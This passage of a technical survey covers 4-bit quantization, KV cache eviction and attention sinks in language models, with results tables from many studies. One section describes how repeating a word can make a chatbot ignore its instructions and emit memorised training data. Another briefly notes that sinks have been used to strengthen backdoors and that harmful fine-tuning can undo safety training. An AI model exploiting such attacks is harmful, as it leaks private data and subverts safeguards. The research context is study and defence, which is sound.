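NVIDIA's Blackwell processors can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly in two formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both store each value as a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The formats differ in their scales (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026, *FLAMIA*). MXFP4, an open standard, has one power-of-two scale for each block of 32 values. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, has one 8-bit floating-point scale for each block of 16 values, plus one scale for the whole tensor. The hardware applies the block scales as it adds up the products.

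Small blocks already confine most of the error caused by an outlier to the values that share its block. If one of 4,096 values is 1,000 and the rest are near 1, NVFP4 gives the outlier's block a scale of about 167. The other 15 values in that block round to zero, but the 4,080 values outside it keep their normal precision.

Rotating the vector first would do more harm than good here. Every block would then hold values of about 15.6, give or take 1. The largest of 16 such values is typically around 17.4, which sets the scale to 2.9 and makes 11.6 the next representable magnitude down. Most of the values would round to 17.4, and the small differences that carry the ordinary content would largely vanish in every block. With milder outliers, either approach could work better.

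*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) tested this on six models with 4-bit weights and activations in MXFP4. The table gives perplexity with and without a random Hadamard rotation of the whole vector.

| Model | 16-bit | Plain rounding | With rotation | GPTQ | GPTQ with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 7.08 | 13.09 | 6.56 | 6.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.90 | 7.03 | 5.41 | 5.57 |
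| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.14 | 8.23 | 9.56 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 15.91 | 17.86 | 13.35 | 12.78 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 10.27 | 13.36 | 9.50 | 9.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 6.56 | 6.65 | 6.00 | 5.73 |

Rotation hurt all six models with plain rounding. With GPTQ, it helped three, hurt two and made no difference to one, so the paper's conclusion that rotation and MXFP4 are incompatible is too strong.

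The paper attributes this to the power-of-two scales. For a block whose largest value is 17.4, the ideal scale is 2.9, but the nearest scales MXFP4 allows are 2 and 4. A scale of 2 clips the value to 12, while a scale of 4 leaves the top magnitude of 24 unused. Rotation also enlarges many small values. In LLaMA-3-8B, it eliminated nearly all activations above 3, which had made up about 1% of the total, but raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%.

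Random rotation also hurt a 4-bit integer format with blocks of 32 and precise 16-bit scales, so power-of-two scales can't be the whole explanation. Small blocks seem to be enough to make a full rotation harmful, and coarse scales make it worse. In *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of 200 works, Jokar (2026) treats the difference between full and block rotations in MXFP4 as unexplained.

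A block rotation applies a small Hadamard matrix within each block. In a block of 32 values, a single 1,000 among zeros becomes 32 values of magnitude about 177, and the other blocks don't change. The MXFP4 paper reports that block rotation improves accuracy substantially. But rotation doesn't always help. A plain Hadamard matrix turns 32 equal values of 1 into one value of about 5.7 and 31 zeros. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) shows that the benefit depends on how unevenly the values in each block are distributed. Larger blocks usually reduce the largest value further but take more computation.

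In November 2026, Velikonivtsev and colleagues reported a test in which rotation had opposite effects in the two formats. They quantized queries and keys, with outlier dimensions in the keys, and measured the cosine similarity to the exact result, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Format | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 0.937 | 0.857 |
| MXFP4 | 0.749 | 0.816 |

The plain-rounding results above, which the MXFP4 result seems to contradict, came from whole models, where most of the quantized vectors have thousands of dimensions. In MXFP4, one outlier spoils 31 neighbours, which is almost a quarter of the vector in an attention head with 128 dimensions but less than 1% of a hidden state with 4,096. Spreading the outlier can therefore help much more in the attention head. In NVFP4, an outlier spoils only 15 neighbours, which may be why rotation didn't help there.

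The single test also provides little evidence about training, where the effect of rotation was within the noise. *FLAMIA* leaves rotation on by default for heads of this size, including in its NVFP4 version.

Released models use rotation less than the research literature might suggest. Jokar found that the leading mixture-of-experts models with 4-bit weights from 2025 and 2026 used block scales, protected sensitive tensors and control during training, but no rotation or rescaling. Developers who released models with NVFP4 activations didn't mention rotation. Some other developers have published rotated 4-bit versions of their models.

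### Training in four bits

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications, which compute the output, the gradient of the input and the gradient of the weights. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA found no measurable benefit from Hadamard transforms in the first two, at least in smaller models, and suggested that the format already covers a wide enough range. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also leaves them out of the forward pass, and *TetraJet-v2* (2025) uses them in the backward pass to control rounding noise.

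The weight gradient is a sum over tokens, so, unlike in the forward pass, each block contains the values of one dimension at 16 or 32 consecutive tokens. An outlier dimension therefore shares its blocks mostly with other large values and does little harm. However, a massive activation or a token with an unusually large gradient reduces the precision of the neighbouring tokens' values. Mixing the tokens with a Hadamard matrix spreads both kinds of large value across tokens.

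Three 2026 papers compare low-precision training with matched 16-bit runs. Velikonivtsev's team quantized only the attention calculation.

| Study | Model and training text | 16-bit loss | Low-precision loss | What stays in higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B design, about 2 billion tokens | 3.328 | 3.335 | output layer, expert router, attention products |
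| Ding and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 64 billion tokens | 2.267 | 2.286 | a small part of each weight matrix, three of seven attention products |
| Velikonivtsev and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.392 | 2.406 | all weight layers (16 bits), all attention products except query times key (8 bits) |

All three also keep high-precision versions of some quantities outside the matrix multiplications. *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quantizes the most, since it also stores the optimiser's running averages in 4 bits. It keeps the most important directions of each weight matrix in 16 bits. In a smaller model with only the weight layers quantized, this reduced the loss gap from 1.40% to 0.61%.

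In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker AMD got their largest improvement from a fix for weights that flip back and forth between two neighbouring 4-bit values. A weight can flip because it is close to the boundary between them, or because an outlier in its block keeps changing the scale. The fix moves such weights to the nearest 4-bit value. It cut the extra training steps needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%.

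Clipping outliers didn't improve the AMD team's training runs, although it had reduced the error in tests of single operations. Those tests used artificial data in which one in 200 values, chosen at random, was about 100 times larger than normal. The GPT-OSS design has learned sinks, and the released GPT-OSS models have no massive activations, so there may have been little to clip in the training runs.

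The run also lasted only 2 billion tokens, which may be too few for the worst outliers to appear. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* found that the largest activations kept growing throughout training. In their full training runs, both the AMD team and Ding's team simulated 4-bit arithmetic on 16-bit hardware. The losses are still informative, but the runs don't show how much time 4-bit training would save.

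Shared scales can also make the training loss misleadingly low. If a scale covers several tokens, a large value at a later token changes the rounding of earlier tokens, and the model can learn to use this rounding to help predict later tokens. In small models with this flaw, Velikonivtsev and colleagues measured losses of 0.811 to 0.827, compared with 0.852 for a 16-bit model. With exact attention, the same models had losses of 0.888 to 0.940.

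A model can also adapt to 4-bit numbers after pretraining. In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with its weights, activations and cache in NVFP4. It scored 65.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 65.5% for the same model fine-tuned in 16 bits.

They also found that most of the harm to 4-bit reasoning came at tokens where the original model was nearly certain, such as digits and operators. The correct token usually remained the most likely one, but the alternatives gained probability, so the model occasionally picked a wrong digit and the rest of the solution failed. An average such as perplexity can easily miss these errors.

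### Removing outliers or handling them afterwards

Anyone working with a finished model has to handle the outliers it already has, while a developer planning a new model can also try to prevent them with gates, a different optimiser or a change such as V-scale.

Preventing outliers should help most when many values share a coarse scale, such as a fixed 8-bit scale for all tokens, and V-scale did help most in that setting. NVFP4's small blocks already limit the damage from outliers, so preventing them helps less there. It could still avoid the extra run-time computation that rotations require and make the choice of sample texts less important.

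The results so far don't show which approach is better, because the two kinds of study start from different models. LLaMA2-7B lost 4.2 points of average accuracy at 4 bits with *QuaRot*, and a model with gated attention and gated normalisation lost 1.2 points with SmoothQuant. But the second model is larger, was trained on different data and was evaluated on different tests. The gates also raised its 16-bit score, a gain unrelated to quantization.

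A fair comparison would train a standard and an outlier-free model on the same data, each at its own best learning rate and with several random seeds. It would then quantize both to the same format, using whichever outlier remedy works best for each. The standard model should get a rotation or a stored prefix where these help, since SmoothQuant alone is a weak baseline at 4 bits. Both models should also use the same weight-rounding method, because in MXFP4, switching from plain rounding to GPTQ reversed the effect of rotation in three of six models. The comparison should include long reasoning problems and measure speed on real 4-bit hardware. It should also report 16-bit scores, so that a better model isn't mistaken for one that is easier to quantize.

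## Experiments on shortening and compressing the attention cache

Quantization stores each of a model's numbers in fewer bits. On long texts, most of those numbers are in the attention cache, which holds the keys and values of past tokens, so developers also try to store them for fewer tokens.

The cache grows in proportion to the text. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values that 32 query heads share in groups of four. Each key and each value contains 128 numbers, so one token adds

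2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers

or 131,072 bytes at 16-bit precision. A text of 1,048,576 tokens therefore takes 137 GB, the figure that Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) also give in *DuoAttention*. The model's weights take only about 16 GB, and the processors in their tests have 80 GB. Generation also slows down, because the model reads the whole cache for each new token.

### Why a sliding window fails

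The simplest way to shorten the cache is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent tokens and discards the rest. In their 2023 paper on attention sinks, Xiao and colleagues showed that this fails as soon as the first tokens leave the window. They ran four models on 400,000 tokens of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others. The table gives the perplexity when the cache permanently reserves some places for the first tokens of the text.

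| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,360 | 460 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

Only Llama-2-7B needs more than one or two initial tokens, though the paper draws this conclusion more generally. The researchers suspect that Llama-2 learned to use several sinks because most of its training sequences began with an arbitrary token. The content of these tokens hardly matters. In Llama-2-13B, keeping the four original tokens lowered perplexity from 5,158 to 5.40, and replacing them with four line breaks gave 5.60.

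The softmax denominator explains the failure. Suppose a head gives the sink a share a of its attention. Discarding the sink removes its term from the denominator, so for every other token

new weight = old weight / (1 − a)

In the earlier example, with one token at logit 8 and 99 at logit 0, a is about 0.97 and the other weights grow 31-fold. A head that was adding almost nothing to the hidden state now adds a full-strength average of recent value vectors. This happens in most heads at once, and the later layers were not trained to handle it.

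*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) distinguishes between removing a token and only setting its value vector to zero, which leaves its key in the softmax denominator. A sink's value vector is already close to zero, so most of the damage from removing a sink must come from losing its key.

StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a sliding window of recent tokens in the cache. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so positions never exceed those used in training. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, for example, it numbers them 0 to 6 and the next token 7. With StreamingLLM, Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens. Recomputing the window for every new token gives similar perplexity but can take 22 times as long.

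The team also fed Llama-2-70B-Chat a continuous stream of science exam questions. The model answered 91.4% correctly with StreamingLLM, 0.1% with a plain window, and 91.3% when it saw each question separately. Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA had added the method to their software by January 2024, according to MIT HAN Lab.

### Training with a dedicated sink token

Among the team's 160-million-parameter models, the one trained with a dedicated sink token needed to keep only that token as an attention sink. The table gives the perplexities with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

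| First tokens kept | Standard | Miller's softmax | Sink token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

A dedicated sink token helps only slightly. With one initial token kept in the cache, the standard model's perplexity is within 3% of the sink-token model's, and it levels off with two. The sink-token model depends on its sink token far more than the standard model depends on its first token. A version trained with two sink tokens needed both.

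### Stable text without memory

StreamingLLM keeps generation stable, but the model can't recall text that has been discarded from the cache. Xiao and colleagues asked a Llama-2 model with a 32,000-token context about facts from earlier in a stream. With a 2,048-token cache, it answered 75% of the questions correctly when the fact was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 tokens back.

*Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026) measured stability and recall in one experiment. After 128,000 tokens, perplexity was 1.04 times its short-text level with StreamingLLM and 5.40 times with a plain window. With both methods, recall was 97% to 98% for facts still in the cache, but only 26%, about chance, at twice the window's length. Perplexity is a poor measure of long-term recall because nearby text is enough to predict most words.

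The opening of a prompt can also matter because of what it says. On questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 with the first four tokens and the most recent 3,496, and 18.2 with the first 1,750 and the most recent 1,750. A method that keeps a long stretch of early text may therefore benefit from preserving instructions or facts as well as sinks.

### Streaming heads and retrieval heads

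Discarding text harms only the heads that would have read it. *DuoAttention* distinguishes retrieval heads, which need the whole text, from streaming heads, which need only the sinks and recent tokens. To find them, the team gave each set of keys and values a number α between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of the output:

output = α · (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) · (attention to sinks and recent tokens)

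Training changed only the α value of each attention head, not the model's weights, and used long texts with ten 32-word passkeys hidden in them. It kept the final hidden states close to the original model's while the model recalled the passkeys, and a penalty pushed every α towards zero. Heads whose α stayed high kept a full cache.

A Llama-2-7B model that kept full caches for a quarter of its heads found a sentence hidden in a long text about as well as it did with full attention. A Llama-3-8B model did the same with full caches for half of its key-value sets, in texts of up to about a million tokens. Total memory fell by a factor of up to 2.55 for Llama-2-7B and up to 1.67 for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B probably needs the larger share because four heads share each key-value set, and the set must be kept in full if any of them is a retrieval head.

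The division also helps on short tasks. Llama-3-70B solved 47.9% of a set of programming problems with the full cache. With half the cache, it solved 47.1% using *DuoAttention* and 5.6% using StreamingLLM. Streaming heads can still do useful work with recent tokens, so they differ from the idle heads that researchers can delete.

### Eviction rules

Other methods rank the tokens and evict the lowest-ranked. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and SnapKV keeps those that the latest queries attend to, along with their neighbours. Nearly every later method also exempts the first few tokens and a recent window from eviction, according to *BellowsKV* (2026).

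Later queries can't attend to an evicted token, and tokens are evicted before those queries exist. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested five eviction rules, including StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV, on Llama 3 and Qwen2 models given several instructions at once. The rules evicted more of some instructions than of others, and the models followed the more heavily evicted instructions much worse.

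### Finding sinks before quantizing the cache

Developers can also keep every token and store the cache with fewer bits, but they still need to protect the sink tokens. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) reports significant gains at high compression from leaving these tokens uncompressed.

Quantization methods usually protect sinks by keeping the first few tokens at 16 bits, but this misses sinks elsewhere. *KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) shows a prompt on which LLaMA2-7B has sinks at the first and fifteenth tokens. A sink's key and value are unusually small, which can widen the range a quantization scale must cover. Suppose one dimension of the keys lies between 9 and 11 at ordinary tokens and near 0 at a sink. Including the sink increases the width of the range from 2 to about 11, so the quantization steps become more than five times as coarse. When Su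 and Yuan fixed the ranges in advance, leaving out the sinks reduced the 4-bit error in the keys by 81% with per-token scales and by 43% with per-dimension scales.

The method finds attention sinks by their massive activations. At the layer where these appear, it selects the tokens with the largest values in one known dimension and keeps their keys and values at 16 bits. It does this once, while the model processes the prompt, and doesn't need the attention weights, which fast attention routines don't expose. It would miss a sink that forms later, in the generated text, or one that has no massive activation.

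In LLaMA2-70B with a 4-bit cache, protecting five tokens chosen by KVSink kept perplexity within 2.5 of the 16-bit level, while protecting the first five tokens gave a perplexity of 59.5. Adding KVSink to KVQuant, a 2-bit method that already protects the first token, lowered perplexity in LLaMA2-13B from 16.26 to 5.10, compared with 4.57 at 16 bits. This second comparison is less even, because the version with KVSink protects five tokens instead of one, and Sun and colleagues had found massive activations only at this model's starting token.

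### Sliding windows against linear attention

Several methods avoid a growing cache by converting a trained softmax model to linear attention with some extra training. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* that papers on these methods mostly compare them with sliding windows that have no sinks, which we know fail. They instead tested a sliding window that kept the first four tokens and the 60 most recent, without any training, on models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters.

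This window of 64 tokens retained 99.0% of the original models' average score on six multiple-choice tests, and 93.2% of their score on MMLU, where it lost the most. The best of 12 conversion methods, QRWKV6, retained 99.1% of the average and 92.4% on MMLU. The window had the best average in nine of 11 comparisons between versions of the same model. One of the nine, QwQ-32B, is doubtful because its scores with the window are identical to the original model's on all six tests. Every other model lost 2.8 to 6.2 points on MMLU with the window.

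These tests require little memory, since the question and answer often fit inside the window. Writing out solutions is much harder. The next table shows average scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval).

| Model | Full attention | Window of 64 | Window of 256 | Window of 512 | Best converted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.8 | 6.4 | 32.8 | 40.7 | 37.4 |
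| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8 | 5.2 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 65.0 | 8.8 | 41.0 | 53.6 | 40.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.8 | 8.0 | 43.4 | 50.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8 | 6.8 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 7.3 |

The 64-token window, which did well on multiple-choice tests, nearly always fails here. A 512-token window beats every converted model but uses more memory than the linear state, at least in the small test network where the team measured memory. A 256-token window still beats the converted versions of four of the five models, so extra memory doesn't explain most of the window's lead.

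Neither approach works well for recall over long texts. On the hardest version of a test that hides an item in about 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B found the item in 23% of cases with the 512-token window, 6% with the best conversion and nearly 100% with full attention. An item placed at random would fall inside the window about 12% of the time, which could account for half of the window's success. On BABILong, which hides simple facts in long books, one converted version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 48.4 at 8,000 tokens, compared with 43.6 for the window.

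The comparison is a fair test of converting models with little compute, and a window with sinks is the baseline that such methods should have to beat. It doesn't show that sliding windows beat linear attention in general, because Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left out hybrids that keep some full attention layers and models trained with linear attention from the start. Kimi K3 belongs to both of these groups.

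### Models that may have no sink to protect

In a model with gated attention, discarding the first token should do little harm. In a model with learned sinks, the trained term stays in the softmax denominator whichever tokens the cache discards, as long as the compression software includes it. Reserving four places in the cache for the first tokens may then be unnecessary, though it takes almost no memory. KVSink would find few sinks to preserve. Rules that rank tokens by attention need more scrutiny, because they lose a stable target and depend more on the latest queries.

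In *ValueDiff*, Park, Choi and Lee (2026) tested eviction on such models. They measured sink ratios of 0.86 to 0.90 in Llama 3 models and close to zero in the gated Qwen3.5 models and in GPT-OSS-20B, which has learned sinks. The table shows the percentage of the full-cache score that each method retained on RULER, a long-text test, with texts of about 8,000 tokens and a cache limited to 2,000. TOVA and SnapKV rank tokens by attention. KeyDiff keeps tokens whose keys point away from the average key, and ValueDiff keeps those whose value vectors lie far from the average.

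| Model | StreamingLLM | TOVA | SnapKV | KeyDiff | ValueDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 40.1 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 89.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (gated) | 42.0 | 42.0 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (gated) | 42.9 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (learned sink) | 39.3 | 54.2 | 80.2 | 88.9 | 91.3 |

StreamingLLM retains about 40% in all four models, which doesn't support Park and colleagues' argument that it does even worse in models without strong sinks. Its losses here come from the text it discards. TOVA does worse in the newer models, while SnapKV shows no consistent change. ValueDiff leads in all three newer models, but KeyDiff is only 2 to 4 points behind, so keys remain informative without a strong sink.

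Every method in this test kept the first token, so the results don't show whether a gated model can work without it. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 model with Miller's softmax, whose perplexity rose to 29,214 when its first tokens were dropped from the cache, even though its heads could attend to nothing without them. The GPT-OSS results should also be read with caution, because other teams have measured first-token sinks in that model. A direct test would compare the perplexity of a gated model and a learned-sink model over a long text, using a plain sliding window with and without the first four tokens.

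## Effects on what models say and on reading their internals

Too many attention sinks can cause trouble, most clearly when a model has to repeat one word. Some models do this for a while, then drift into unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same request could make ChatGPT ignore its usual instructions and reproduce memorised training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the failure to the circuit that creates attention sinks.

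### Why repeated words look like first tokens

In the first layer of LLaMA2-7B, heads tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has no other token to attend to, so its output differs from that of later tokens. Unit 912 in the first feed-forward block is enough on its own to distinguish the two. In the next layer, units 7890 and 10411, which Mao's team also found, turn this difference into a massive activation.

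A long run of one word defeats this test. Llama's position encoding affects only queries and keys, so all copies of a word have the same value vector in the first layer. If a head gives a share p of its attention to the text before the run, its output at the latest copy is

p · (average value of the earlier text) + (1 − p) · (value of the repeated word)

A first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is its own value. A repeated token would give the same output if p, the share of its attention that goes to BOS, were zero. Suppose BOS has a logit of 5 and is followed only by copies of one token, each with a logit of 0. BOS gets 94% of the attention when there are 10 copies, but only 13% when there are 1,000. Yona's team proves that as the run grows, the last copy's final representation approaches that of the same token on its own.

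The later copies therefore develop massive activations and attract attention as if each were a first token. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Zeroing the responsible units shrank the hidden states of both the first token and the repeated ones, so the shared mechanism is well established. But in LLaMA2-7B, repeating "dust" or "bit" created no sinks.

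The team's correction lets only the first token become a sink. It takes unit 7890's value at the second token, where no sink should form, and copies it to every later token, including those the model generates. With the correction, LLaMA2-7B's scores on five standard tests changed by −0.2 to +1.0 points, while Mistral-7B's all fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The team gives examples of the correction working on repeated prompts but doesn't report failure rates before and after, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

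Blocking repeated words would not be enough, because different words that rely on the same first-layer head can also trigger the circuit. The link to memorised text is weaker. After 50 repetitions of "as", Pythia-12B wrote a description of 3D printing that resembles a page in its training data, but the two share ideas more than wording, and many pages explain 3D printing similarly. The team says it doesn't know how extra sinks would lead to leaks.

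### Turning sinks up or down

Other researchers change the sinks in a trained model to improve its answers. In *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024, not the team that found super weights) reduced attention to later sinks, such as full stops and line breaks, but left the first token alone. They shared the freed attention among the other tokens in proportion to what each already had. When they did this in one head of Llama2-7B-chat at a time, accuracy on MMLU rose for more than 76% of the heads. It fell for some others, so their method, ACT, uses labelled examples to choose which heads to adjust.

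Without worked examples in the prompt, ACT raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests from 62.1% to 63.8% in Llama2-7B-chat and from 61.9% to 69.2% in Llama-30B. With five worked examples, the gain was 1.0 point in Llama2-7B-chat and 0.3 points in Llama2-13B-chat. ACT may therefore help partly by making the model more likely to give the expected kind of answer, as worked examples also do.

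Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, changed attention to the first token instead. They multiply its weight a_0 by a factor γ and rescale all the weights so that they still add up to one:

new a_0 = γ · a_0 / D, new a_j = a_j / D, where D = 1 + (γ − 1) · a_0

If a_0 is 0.6 and γ is 0.5, the first token's share falls to 0.43 and every other token's share rises by 43%. Han's team describes this as sharpening attention, but the ratios between the other tokens' shares don't change. Because the first token's value vector is usually short, the change mainly makes the head's output about 43% larger. ZeroTuning thus works like a crude attention gate, with one setting per task instead of one per token.

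The team used labelled examples to choose the heads and γ, and compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Auto-PASTA, an earlier method, increases attention to words that a language model has identified as important. The scores are average accuracies over seven tests of each type.

| Method | Classification | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.59 | 58.84 |
| ACT | 60.11 | 59.15 |
| Auto-PASTA | 63.73 | 60.18 |
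| ZeroTuning | 71.44 | 61.48 |

The large classification gain comes partly from tests on which the original model did worse than guessing. Accuracy rose from 44.6% to 66.6% on a test of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, and from 14.0% to 26.2% on a test with six categories. A model that scores below chance is probably favouring one label or giving answers in the wrong form, so these gains don't show better understanding of the text.

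Ordinary fine-tuning can improve accuracy about as much as ZeroTuning. With 500 labelled examples from a set of yes-or-no questions, ZeroTuning raised accuracy from 69.6% to 82.4%, and a small amount of fine-tuning raised it to 81.2%. Using both gave 83.6%.

### Storing the prompt in the first token

As a model writes a long answer, its attention can drift from the prompt to its own recent text, while attention to the first token stays high. In *SinkTrack*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) therefore tried to store information about the prompt in the first token. When they overwrote its value vector with an average of the image or prompt, the model produced meaningless text. This is unsurprising, because heads that had attended to the first token to add almost nothing to their output would then add the new content at every position.

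SinkTrack makes a gentler change, altering only how the first token is processed. At every fifth layer, it uses attention to update that token from the vectors of the image or instructions. On M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 44.1% with a prompt to think step by step and 66.9% with SinkTrack. The average gain across four image tests was 10 points for this model, but only 0.6 points for Gemma-3-12B.

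A later comparison did not reproduce the large gain. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on M3CoT and got 63.0% with step-by-step prompting alone and 62.7% with SinkTrack. They required answers in a fixed format, which may explain why their baseline was almost 19 points higher than the earlier one.

Zhu's method changes the causal mask at one layer, and only while the model processes the prompt. At that layer, the first token can attend to the whole prompt, so it becomes a summary that later tokens can use. The table gives average scores over four tests, with step-by-step prompting for every method.

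| Model and tests | Prompting alone | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 72.6 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 77.3 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, images | 67.0 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, images | 72.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.0 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.8 |

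BOS Summary has the highest average in every row, but its lead over the next best method is usually between 0.3 and 1.4 points. The team used a tenth of each test's questions to choose the layer for BOS Summary and the scaling factor for ZeroTuning, but didn't tune SinkTrack for each test. The gains were most consistent on reasoning tests. On QuAC, which asks conversational questions about a passage, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.7 with BOS Summary, lower than the 51.6 it scored when it simply answered without reasoning first.

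The change makes the first token carry information about the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, its hidden state was enough to pick out the right prompt from 500 in up to 97% of cases. But the change also weakens the sink, so either effect could improve the answers. Attention to the first token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, which improved more. Giving the first token a summary of the wrong prompt would help separate the two effects, because it would weaken the sink without supplying useful information.

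### Visual sinks and hallucination

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. One proposed explanation is that visual sinks take attention that should go to the relevant part of the image. In 2025, Kang and colleagues suggested spreading that attention over the other image tokens.

Zhang and colleagues found in October 2026 that these visual sinks come mostly from the language model. They then tested removing the sinks by changing each one's key so that it no longer pointed towards the key of the main text sink. In the four full-attention models with strong visual sinks, the freed attention went to the text sink rather than to the object in the question. Accuracy changed by at most three points.

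They also tried Kang's approach of redirecting attention to the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the relevant object rose to as much as 2.6 times its original level, and in InternVL3.5-8B it doubled or tripled. Accuracy stayed flat in both, so their visual sinks don't appear to take attention that the models need elsewhere. Gemma-4 is the exception, since removing its visual sinks changes the output.

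Zhang's tests ask about small details in large images, so they don't measure hallucination directly. POPE does, by asking whether a named object is present. Several of the sink methods have results on POPE for the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | Tested by | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinkTrack | Liu and colleagues | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| SinkTrack | Zhu and colleagues | 84.9 | 86.5 |
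| ZeroTuning | Zhu and colleagues | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| BOS Summary | Zhu and colleagues | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| SHRINK | Zhu and colleagues | 86.3 | 86.5 |

Differences in prompts and scoring change the baselines by up to 2.6 points, which is more than any method gained. SinkTrack's improvement of about 1.6 to 1.8 points in both tests is the most convincing, though small.

SHRINK, the last method in the table, comes from a second paper by Zhu's team. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, found that the direction of the sink's key also affects attention to ordinary image and question tokens. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, SHRINK removes a fraction β of every key's component along it:

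new k_j = k_j − β · (k_j · u) · u

Unlike ZeroTuning, SHRINK changes how attention is divided among the image and question tokens. Average accuracy on nine tests rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.5 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.8 in Gemma-3-4B. The largest single gain, from 42.6% to 53.4%, was on true-or-false statements about where objects are. Guessing would score about 50%, and the team counted unfinished or unclear answers as wrong, so SHRINK may have helped partly by making the model give complete, clear answers.

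The team also used edits along this direction inside ACG, an existing method that reduces hallucination by steering attention. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, averaged 75.6% on three hallucination tests without ACG, 79.0% with the original version and 79.9% with the edited one. Steering attention can therefore reduce hallucination, and editing along the sink's key direction is a useful way to do it, but these results don't show that sinks cause hallucination.

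### Sinks in fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. *Surgery* (2026) presents a defence that uses attention sinks to limit this damage. It notes that other work has used sinks to make backdoors more effective, where a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Researchers have also linked sinks to the failure of unlearning, the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model.

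### Misleading similarity scores

Researchers often compare hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few outlier dimensions can dominate this measure. Suppose two vectors of 4,096 numbers both have 100 in the same dimension, while their other 4,095 values are all 1 or −1 and have no overall correlation. Then

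cosine = 100² / (100² + 4,095) = 0.71

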